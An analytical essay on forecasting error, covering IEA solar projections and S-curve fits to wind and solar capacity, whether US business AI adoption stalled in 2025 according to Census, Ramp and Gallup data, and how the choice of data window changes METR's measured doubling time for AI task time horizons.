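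Policy assumptions don't explain all of the error, because companies trying to forecast the market also underestimated yearly solar additions, even about two years ahead. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected between 124 and 157 GW of installations in 2021, and later raised this to between 160 and 209 GW. Wood Mackenzie forecast in 2019 that additions would peak at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, but the industry soon passed that.

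The IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while most of its projections of solar power were far too low, according to a study of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022 described by pv magazine. World energy use grew by only 2.6% a year from 1965 to 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond, so assuming little change was much safer for total demand than for solar.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses Hoekstra's chart as an example of people expecting an exponential trend to flatten just when they happen to be looking at it. The IEA's flat lines do resemble a premature S-curve fit, but they came from scenarios with policy assumptions.

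### Logistic ceilings for wind and solar

Hansen and colleagues fitted S-curves to worldwide wind and solar capacity up to 2015. They estimated a combined ceiling of about 1,600 GW, which the world would reach around 2030. An optimistic version that added industry forecasts for the next few years raised the ceiling to 1,800 GW. According to IRENA, capacity had reached 3,688 GW by the end of 2025, more than twice the optimistic ceiling.

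Their separate fits for solar and wind gave even lower ceilings. They also fitted exponential curves, which grew on the logarithmic scale by 0.30 to 0.35 a year for solar and 0.17 to 0.20 for wind. The table shows that growth continued for ten years from the 2015 level.

| Capacity in GW | 2015 | Logistic ceiling | Exponential, 2025 | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 229 | 314 to 397 | 4,600 to 7,600 | 2,397 |
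| Wind | 433 | 640 to 832 | 2,400 to 3,200 | 1,291 |

Neither the logistic nor the exponential curve gave a good ten-year forecast of solar or wind deployment. Solar reached six times the ceiling set by the logistic curve, while the exponential forecast was two to three times too high. For wind, the exponential forecast was further off than the logistic ceiling. The range between the two curves was too wide for most planning.

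Farmer and Lafond's own extrapolation of solar deployment, which they presented without error estimates, was also too high. They assumed that growth would continue at 42.5% a year and projected that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. On that path, its share would have been around 6% to 8% in 2024. According to IRENA, solar supplied 6.8% of electricity that year. Electricity accounts for about 40% of primary energy use, so solar's share of total energy was probably below 3%.

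There was reason to doubt the logistic fits at the time. They placed the inflection point at the end of the data, in 2013 or 2014 for solar and between 2013 and 2015 for wind, and fits to partial curves tend to place it there. The estimated ceilings also depended on whether Hansen and colleagues combined solar and wind before fitting. The upper ends of the separate ranges add up to 1,229 GW, close to the bottom of the combined fit's range of 1,218 to 1,633 GW.

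Hansen and colleagues based their case partly on a significant decline in wind's percentage growth rate over the years and a sharp drop in solar's after 2010. But growth then slowed less than the logistic curves required. Solar capacity grew by 29% in 2015 and 27% in 2025, and wind capacity grew by 17% in 2015 and 14% in 2025.

They also reported that logistic curves fitted only to pre-1985 data would have predicted the ceilings for European hydropower and worldwide nuclear power to within 20%. The hydropower result is weak support because growth had already peaked in the late 1960s. The nuclear test was harder because growth peaked in 1982 or 1983, just before the cutoff. But they list only four nuclear readings from before 1985 to fit a three-parameter curve, and they don't show the fit.

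Rypdal (2017) argued in a critique, *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred*, that the worldwide capacity data could not distinguish exponential from logistic growth. The journal did not accept the revised manuscript, but later capacity figures support the warning against inferring a ceiling. Rypdal (2018), in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, added a power law, under which the growth rate falls but capacity never reaches a limit. A falling growth rate is therefore not evidence of a ceiling by itself.

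The peak-oil forecasts described earlier failed at both long and short horizons. Hubbert's forecasts put the world peak 29 to 44 years ahead, while later forecasters expected it soon.

The date of a logistic curve's inflection point is hard to predict partly because estimates of the ceiling change. Early on the curve, doubling the estimated ceiling delays the inflection point by one doubling time, which is about three years if growth is 27% a year, as for solar capacity in 2025, and about ten years if it is 7%. The long-run pattern in oil's price has held up better than any forecast of when oil would peak. Farmer and Lafond report that, after inflation, fossil fuels show no long-term downward trend in cost, and coal costs about what it did in 1890. Knowing this would have helped to forecast average prices over decades, but not the next year's price.

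### What national growth curves add

Countries started building wind and solar power at different times, so those further along might show what comes next for the rest. To test this, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) fitted S-curves to national data in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*. According to their summary for The Breakthrough Institute, *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, they examined the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95% of the world's electricity. In more than half of these, wind and solar had passed 1% of supply, the point they call take-off. Most of the countries with steady growth had passed the inflection point.

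For those countries, Cherp and colleagues could measure the maximum growth rate, which averaged 0.8% of total electricity supply a year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar. Growth was much faster in some small countries, reaching 2.6% for wind in Ireland and 1.8% for solar in Chile, but large countries rarely exceeded 1.5% for wind or 1.1% for solar. Growth was no faster in countries that started later. Cherp and colleagues concluded that many climate scenarios assumed faster worldwide growth than any large country had achieved.

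The maximum growth rate is a more reliable measure than the ceiling because it depends little on the choice of S-curve. But it can be measured only once growth has stopped accelerating. Before then, a national curve shows how fast growth is accelerating but gives little indication of what the maximum rate will be.

IRENA's figures imply that solar's share of world electricity rose by about 1.3 percentage points in 2024, a faster rise than the 2021 study found in almost any large country. One year's increase is noisier than a fitted maximum, but those earlier national rates clearly weren't an upper limit.

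Jakhmola and colleagues, who include three members of the 2021 team, extended the work with data to 2023. By then, onshore wind had taken off in 63 countries and solar in 90. They found that an inflection point in a national curve is often temporary, because a change in subsidies or market rules can start another pulse of growth. In some countries, including China, Greece and Australia, later growth was faster than the first pulse. A logistic curve fitted after the first peak would have forecast a slowdown that did not last. Over several pulses, growth tends to be roughly linear, neither exponential nor close to levelling off.

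Jakhmola and colleagues' forecasting model, PROLONG, uses this pattern. It simulates 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries whose growth follows one or two pulses. A machine-learning method then learns how early national data relate to the later worldwide curve, and the model applies this relationship to real countries. The researchers backtested the model by using data up to 2015 to forecast shares of world electricity eight years ahead.

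| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential fit | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic fit | 5% | 1.5% |
| PROLONG, median | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

PROLONG did much better than either simple curve, and also beat both in tests on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. However, Jakhmola and colleagues designed it knowing how all five technologies had developed, and kept the version that performed best for each one. Forecasting future years would be a stricter test.

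PROLONG's forecast for solar in 2030 is one such test still under way. Its median is 12.3% of world electricity, with a 50% range of 10.6% to 14.8%. If solar's share kept rising by 1.3 points a year from its 2024 level, it would reach about 14.6% by 2030, near the top of that range. The IEA has become more optimistic as well. Its 2024 stated-policies scenario was above PROLONG's 50% range for solar, so it may no longer be right to expect the IEA's forecasts to be too low.

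Jakhmola and colleagues think that, for the next five years, industry forecasts based on individual projects are usually more accurate than their own. PROLONG's 90% range for solar's share of electricity is 8.5% to 18.1% in 2030 and 9.8% to 46.5% in 2050. The 2030 range could help a grid operator decide how much capacity to prepare for. The 2050 range is less useful because it includes both a minor share and almost half of all electricity.

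## Did the 2025 data show AI adoption levelling off?

AI adoption among American businesses did not level off for good in 2025. Several surveys and spending figures seemed to show that it had stopped growing in the second half of the year, but later readings were higher. Growth probably did slow for a few months, though the sources disagree about which months.

### How the Census Bureau counts firms

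Since September 2023, the Census Bureau has asked American employers about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample has about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six panels, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) Data*. A different panel responds every two weeks, so each business answers once every 12 weeks for a year. According to Allen, each survey in late 2025 received about 20,000 responses.

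Successive surveys therefore cover different firms. If the second shows higher adoption, more firms may have adopted AI, or the second panel may contain more users. An average of six successive surveys covers every panel once. Every two weeks, the average replaces one panel's old answers with its new ones, so lasting differences between panels no longer distort the change. The average responds late to changes in adoption because it mixes answers from the past 12 weeks.

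Measured adoption can fluctuate from one reading to the next. The economist Ara Kharazian noted in *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* that the Census rate for all firms had dropped from 9.3% in June 2025 to 8.4% in July. By September it was about 10%.

### The fall at large firms

In September 2025 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, charted the six-survey average by firm size in *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. He concluded that the data were starting to show a slowdown at companies with more than 250 employees. One Fortune (2025) article reported a fall from 14% to 12%. Another Fortune (2025) article, published a day earlier, put the peak at 13.5% and said the fall might be a blip. Smaller companies showed a similar dip, except for the very smallest, where use kept rising.

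Large firms make up only 2.2% of responses in Allen's breakdown, or about 440 per survey. If those were a simple random sample and the true share was 13%, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points for one survey and 0.7 for a six-survey average. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of up to 0.9 points, so a fall of 1.5 to 2 points is about two standard errors. That would be fair evidence of a real decline if someone had chosen the group and the dates in advance. But the press reports measured the fall from the peak of one of seven lines, and a peak is more likely than other points to include an upward error.

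The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and Fortune noted that those answers did not dip. They deserved some weight, because about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and Allen reports that actual use had reached that level by the end of June. But firms' expectations had been a worse guide before. They were higher in late 2023 and early 2024 than in September 2025, yet actual use rose slowly for most of 2024.

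Over a longer period, the same survey suggested that adoption had sped up. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two connected straight lines to the rate for all firms up to October 2025. The slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Poleg estimated the date of the change from the data and calls the result exploratory. The rate went from 5% at the start of 2024 to about 10% near the end of 2025, which Conversable Economist (2025) described as trending up but not skyrocketing. Large firms are less than 1% of all firms, so their use could fall for two months while the overall rate was rising at the faster pace.

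### The Economist's case for stagnation

The Economist made a broader argument in November 2025, in an article that also appeared as Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*. It weighted the Census answers by employment and estimated that the share had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%. It then cited three other sources:

- Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that 46% of Americans used generative AI at work in June 2025 and 37% in September.
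- Alex Bick of the St. Louis Fed and colleagues found that 12.1% of working-age adults used it at work every day in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later.
- Ramp, a payments company, found that the share of firms using AI had soared to 40% in early 2025 and then levelled off.

Hartley's nine-point fall is hard to reconcile with Gallup's polling. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reported that the share of employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 40% to 45% between the second and third quarters of 2025. Daily use rose from 8% to 10%. Gallup surveyed 23,068 employees that August, so random sampling error can explain only a small part of the rise. The two surveys define use differently, but American workers' use of AI is unlikely to have fallen by a fifth on one definition while rising by an eighth on the other in the same summer, so at least one of the changes probably came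 mostly from how the researchers measured it.

The growth rate in Bick's figures depends heavily on which months are compared. Allen uses the same survey and puts daily use at 12% in November 2025, up 2.9 points in a year. Daily use grew 4% in the year to August 2025 and 32% in the year to November. The Economist and Allen may have calculated their percentages from different populations. If they didn't, daily use fell from 12.1% to 9.1% between August and November 2024, which looks more like measurement error than a quarter of daily users stopping daily use.

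The survey's broader measure, the share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs at all, grew faster in the quarter to November 2025 than in any earlier quarter since the series began in August 2024. The Economist published its article that month, using figures from Bick that ended in August 2025.

The article pointed out that the spread of computers in American homes slowed in the late 1980s before taking off in the 1990s, and it did not claim that AI adoption had reached a ceiling. It also offered less benign explanations for the slowdown, such as middle managers quietly winding down AI projects and firms finding the returns disappointing. None of the adoption series could distinguish between these explanations.

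### A new question and a new series

On 17 November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's reasons. In interviews, some respondents had thought the old question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as producing goods or services. Others had answered no and then described using AI for hiring or accounting.

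Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had argued for most of the year that the old question missed many users. That explains why the Census rate was low, but not why it fell, since a constant undercount doesn't change the direction of a trend.

Multiplying the old series by a constant would not make it match the new one, because the jump between them varied by sector. Allen compares the last readings under the old wording with the first under the new, and the increase ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing. A 44-day government shutdown, which Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* describes, had also interrupted the data. A single line through both series would show use at large firms rising from 12% to 30% in about five months, mostly because the wording changed.

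The change made it harder to tell whether the dip was real, because the old series ended before it could show whether large firms' use of AI in production recovered. Kharazian, who supports the new wording, spoke to a Census economist who had opposed it because the bureau would lose its record of growth from 2023 to 2025.

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew Apollo's chart with data published in October 2026, leaving a gap where the wording of the survey question changed. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the six-survey average under the new wording rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October. That rise is about eight standard errors, by the same rough calculation as before.

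AI use rose later among small firms. The Census Bureau found no significant change between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with fewer than 20 employees, but in Willison's October averages, 21% to 23% of firms in those size groups used AI. Because most firms are very small, these figures imply an average of about 23% for all firms, up from 18% at the end of 2025. Firms' own expectations were roughly right but a little early. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 22% of firms in the winter of 2025–26 expected to use AI within six months, but actual use was still 19.8% in early May.

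The wording changed again on 19 October 2026. To comply with an executive order, the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this was formerly called artificial intelligence, and gives a new list of examples. Willison hopes the explanation will prevent confusion. The six-survey average covers about 12 weeks, so it will mix answers to the old and new wording until at least January 2027. Until then, a small rise or fall in the average could come from the new name.

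### Ramp's monthly readings

Ramp measures AI adoption from payment records instead of survey answers. It processes card and bill payments for more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. This misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, and Ramp's customers may not be typical of American firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That matches Ramp's figure for its own customers and is more than twice the rate that the Census data imply.

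Writers have repeatedly announced a turning point in this series. In June, Mousicos (2025) reported in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* that growth had stalled after ten months. Holmes then reported in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions* that adoption had fallen for the first time on record, from 42.5% in May to 42% in June. Ramp soon updated its model, which made the fall smaller and put June at 41.3%, a revision larger than the fall originally reported.

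| Month of data | Share of Ramp's customers paying for AI | Description at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 43.3% | Growth "re-accelerated" |
| October 2025 | 44.8% | Adoption "re-accelerates" |
| November 2025 | 45% | Adoption "flatlines" |
| December 2025 | 46.6% | Largest monthly rise since April |
| March 2026 | 50.4% | Halfway there |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | Perhaps "the top of the S-curve" |
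| October 2026 | 56.8% | Slightly faster growth than in September |

Kharazian was more cautious than the headlines, writing in Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* that he wasn't yet ready to say the bubble was popping. He expected adoption to climb again if models improved or if firms learned from early adopters. Adoption rose 1.6 points the next month.

Readings several months apart show that growth did slow for a time. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) puts AI adoption at 35% in March 2025. Adoption then rose by about 2 points a month until July 2025, by only 0.4 points a month from July to November, and by about 1.4 points a month from November to March 2026. From March to October 2026 it rose by 0.9 points a month. Ramp has changed its methods, but this hardly affects the comparison for autumn 2025. The figure for that September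 works out to 43.9% from its original reports and 43.8% from its current index.

In June 2026, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* described the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%". Four months later, in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian wrote that growth in new customers had slowed so much that it felt like the top of the S-curve, with the share at 55.9%. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) put the October figure one point higher. The share rose by an average of about 0.7 points a month in August, September and October, compared with 1.0 over the year to September, so he may be right about a slowdown. But growth was even slower between July and November 2025, and then it picked up.

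### A pause or a plateau?

Gallup's quarterly polls cover the whole period with one set of questions. The figures below start with Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*. The 2026 figures come from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, and *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

| Quarter | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
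|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Gallup described the total number of users as flat in the fourth quarter of 2025, and TechRadar's *Is AI adoption at work flatlining?* discussed this in January 2026. The total rose by four points in the next quarter. The number of employees using AI daily grew even in the flat quarter, so use could have kept growing even if the total number of users had levelled off.

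Yearly changes in the Gallup series also depend on the starting quarter. The total rose by 12 points in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but by only 8 in the year to the third, because the later comparison leaves out the jump of summer 2025. It had risen by 19 points over the two years before that, or 9.5 a year. Neither 2026 figure is far enough from 9.5 to show that growth in the number of users has sped up or slowed down.

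These later readings are strong evidence that adoption had not reached a ceiling in 2025. Use rose well above its 2025 level in Ramp's payment records and Gallup's polls, and responses to the new Census question showed it growing throughout 2026. In the UK, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% by January 2026, according to a survey of executives summarised in Klement on Investing's *High hopes*. That period includes the supposed plateau in America.

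A temporary pause is harder to rule out, because adoption can stop rising for six months and still be much higher a year later. Growth in Ramp's data was slow from July to November 2025. Allen saw the Census rate slow in the second quarter, while Gallup's total stalled in the fourth after rising quickly in the third. If one cause, such as the trade wars that The Economist mentioned, had held back all American employers, these slow periods should have overlapped more. Some industries did not slow. In finance, the Census rate under the old question more than doubled in the year to September 2025 and was still climbing when that series ended.

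Most likely, new adoption by firms slowed in mid-to-late 2025, by different amounts across industries, while workers at firms that already had AI used it more often. Slok was right that large firms' reported AI use had declined under the old survey question, but the data could not support a forecast that the decline would continue.

### Summer dips

The same question arose in mid-2023, when ChatGPT's traffic fell and one explanation was that students were on holiday. Later growth showed that the fall was not the start of a plateau, but it did not prove the holiday explanation, because a loss of novelty followed by better models would have produced the same pattern. OpenAI later reported that American coursework messages dropped over the summer, which is better evidence for a seasonal cause.

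The question came up again in August 2026, when Ramp's data showed AI spending falling at the firms that spend the most. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian suggested that engineers' holidays might be a harmless explanation, since spending had also dipped around earlier Novembers and Decembers. He also suggested falling prices. A month later he dropped the holiday explanation because the firms had processed more tokens over the same period while spending hardly grew, and holidays should have reduced both. Comparing spending with token counts let him test the explanation without extra years of data.

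The size of the August dip was uncertain. Among firms paying for AI, the top 1% spent a median of $8,568 per employee in August, 13% less than the $9,873 that Ramp now gives for July. But Ramp's first estimate for July was about $7,400. It raised the figure to about $8,000 when late transactions arrived, and again when it added more AI suppliers to its count. Together, the revisions raised July's figure by a third, more than twice the percentage drop in August. By October, spending per employee in this group had reached $10,200.

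## How does the choice of window change the measured growth of AI capabilities?

In January 2026, METR's data implied that the task time horizon of the best AI models was doubling every 196, 131 or 89 days, depending on whether the trend line started in 2019, 2023 or 2024. After a year of growth at the fastest rate, the time horizon would be almost five times as long as at the slowest. The trend for the same models also changed when METR changed the test tasks.

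### From task results to a doubling time

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts as each task's human time. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

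An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. It fits a logistic curve to the results, in this case to the chance of success and not to growth over time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes humans t minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% task time horizon is

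t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

For 80% success, the right-hand side must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.69, the 80% task time horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A model with a two-hour task time horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks on average, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than adding a new one, just as daily readings add little when errors persist from one day to the next.

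In the last step, METR plots log₂ of each frontier model's task time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises by b doublings a day, the doubling time is 1/b days. The data window affects only this step, while the choice of tasks affects every point on the plot.

### Three starting dates and two sets of tasks

METR calculated doubling times for the three windows with both its old and new task suites. The ranges are confidence intervals, included where METR gave them.

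| Models released since | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because both lines use the same earlier estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR did not retest those models on the new suite.

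Measured growth since 2023 is faster on the new suite because its estimates are lower for early models and higher for later ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and that of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, rose by 11% to 320 minutes. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the estimates doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite an improvement, but neither suite's doubling time is simply the true one with some error added.

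The shorter windows also contain few models. Only 11 of the models that METR tested on the new suite were the best available at their release, and some of those came out before 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. A few months later, METR's trend line for models released since 2024 gave 109 days on the old suite, shorter than Greenblatt's figure for either year. METR had newer models to include and probably also fitted the trend differently. With less than two years of data, the choice of models and fitting method can change the estimated doubling time by a third.

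Mistakes in the analysis have a similar effect. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from taking extreme values. The correction reduced recent models' task time horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' less (METR, 2026). A 20% reduction removes about a third of a doubling from the end of the trend. That would lengthen the doubling time since 2023 by about 5%, and by more in a window containing fewer doublings.

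ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times mostly affect the level of the trend, not its slope. For example, accounting for people's failed attempts raised the task time horizons by 28% to 47%. But ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test one possible bias that could affect the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and task time horizons have grown faster than the plot shows.

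### What the windows imply for a forecast

The table extends each trend on the new suite from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours.

| Forecast horizon | Trend since 2019 | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 hours | 9 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 year | 19 hours | 37 hours | 93 hours |
| 2 years | 70 hours | 255 hours | 1,600 hours |

The choice of window hardly changes the forecasts for the next quarter. Forecasts for one year out range from about half a working week to more than two working weeks, and those for two years out range from less than two working weeks to 40. A company's plans could therefore depend almost entirely on the regression's start date.

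Even with the right window, the range of one-year forecasts would still be wide. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Extending the trend since 2023 for a year from each end of that interval gives 20 to 84 hours, almost as wide a range as the three windows produce. Even if the 320-minute estimate is exactly right, the uncertainty in the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives a range of 26 to 57 hours.

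### A forecast that blended the windows

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who was working at METR by February, forecast the longest 50% task time horizon any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

She explains her reasoning in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Task time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She thought the recent pace might have been faster but wasn't sure, so she raised her median to 24 hours. This gave most of the weight to the long window, since on a logarithmic scale 24 hours is only about a third of the way from that window's 19-hour projection to the 37-hour one. Her 80th percentile was close to the 37-hour projection, so she gave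 the pace since 2024 well under a 20% chance of continuing all year.

Within weeks, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated the task time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally and gave more weight to the model's results on the 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and 4 reliably. AI agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

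Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Reaching that from 12 hours in February would require a doubling time of about 100 days or less, so her revised forecast used both a higher starting point and the growth rate measured over the shorter windows. She raised her forecast more than fourfold after one model release, though the results on individual long tasks supported this better than the 12-hour estimate alone.

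### Single readings near the top of the range

The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Measured from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the central estimate implies a doubling time of about 65 days. The low end of the interval implies no growth, and the high end implies a doubling every three weeks. Some of the error cancels in the comparison because both models attempted the same tasks, but the new estimate was still too uncertain to determine which of the three trends was right.

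The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the hardest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of them. With few failures at the top, little prevents the fitted curve from extending to much longer tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours, the figure he remembered, to 8 or 20. The human times for the long tasks are also less certain. When METR introduced the suite, it had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

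In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 16 hours or more and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval lies inside the one for Opus 4.6. Anyone comparing only these two readings couldn't tell whether capability had stayed the same, doubled or grown several times over.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a critique of the excitement over Mythos Preview, Marcus also called the 50% standard a low bar and pointed out that no data existed for 95% or 99% success. He added that Mythos was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. On the missing data, METR replies that measuring 99% success would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher success rates because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. That is a reasonable guess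 for METR's own tasks, but the company data discussed below suggest that it may not hold for other work.

### Longer tasks for newer models

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. METR added no models to the plot for months after Mythos Preview. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement.

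On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update, which uses tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was about 3.6 months (110 days), between METR's January figures for the windows starting in 2023 and 2024.

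If a working week means 40 hours, models reached tasks of that length within a year of Opus 4.5, so the 37-hour projection was the closest of the three. Cotra's original 80th percentile was also closer than either her first median or her revised guess. This comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks again and the year wasn't quite over. Lee had extrapolated a doubling time of six or seven months and expected week-long tasks some time in 2027, a little later than models reached them.

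Press coverage of the update also mixes up the windows. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describe the original plot as showing a doubling about every four months. METR's original result, from March 2025, was about seven months for models since 2019, and four months is closer to its later estimate for models since 2023. Compared with four months, 3.6 months is almost no acceleration, but compared with seven, it means the pace nearly doubled. Deciding whether the trend really changed requires the tests in the next section.

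The update also found that some abilities were far behind. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement, and a program cannot easily check the answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. A doubling time from the coding tasks is therefore weak evidence of how soon models will be able to choose a research direction.

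### Equal ratios and equal steps

A doubling time treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by changing how METR's formula relates a task's difficulty to the time t it takes a human. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible rising curve, f(log₂ t), shared by all the models. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so 30-minute tasks were only slightly harder than 3-minute tasks.

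This affects how to interpret the 2023 and 2024 windows, because they begin with models in the flat stretch. On the new suite, the first GPT-4 has a task time horizon of 3.5 minutes. In that range, a large ratio between two task time horizons may reflect only a small difference in ability. Estimates changed most under the new method for models with task time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Despite this finding, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly and rescaled it, the results were almost identical to METR's published task time horizons. METR's straight-line method had in effect been tracking ability, even where its conversion into minutes was inaccurate.

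They are more cautious about the future because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond about 30 hours. If it levels off again, task time horizons could rise rapidly with little gain in ability. Cotra describes one way this could happen. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually splits into smaller jobs. If an agent can do each job and another agent can coordinate them, the step from week-long to month-long tasks could be short. She doubts that this will work completely, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Her colleague Tom suggested measuring tasks by how long a large team would need instead, so a month-long project that a team could finish in a week would count as a one-week task.

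### Growth in real company work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that AI companies can train models on almost any automatically gradable task, so it is hard to design ones that don't overestimate real-world performance. The people METR times also lack an employee's background knowledge, so a task that takes them two hours might take someone who knows the project much less time.

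Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) argued that the gap between benchmark-based estimates and real-world performance is large and growing. Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google on how often AI agents succeeded at the work of the companies' own staff. By his calculation, the agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates of the 80% time horizon were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. Naam also reports that OpenAI's 80% task length grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's trend would predict.

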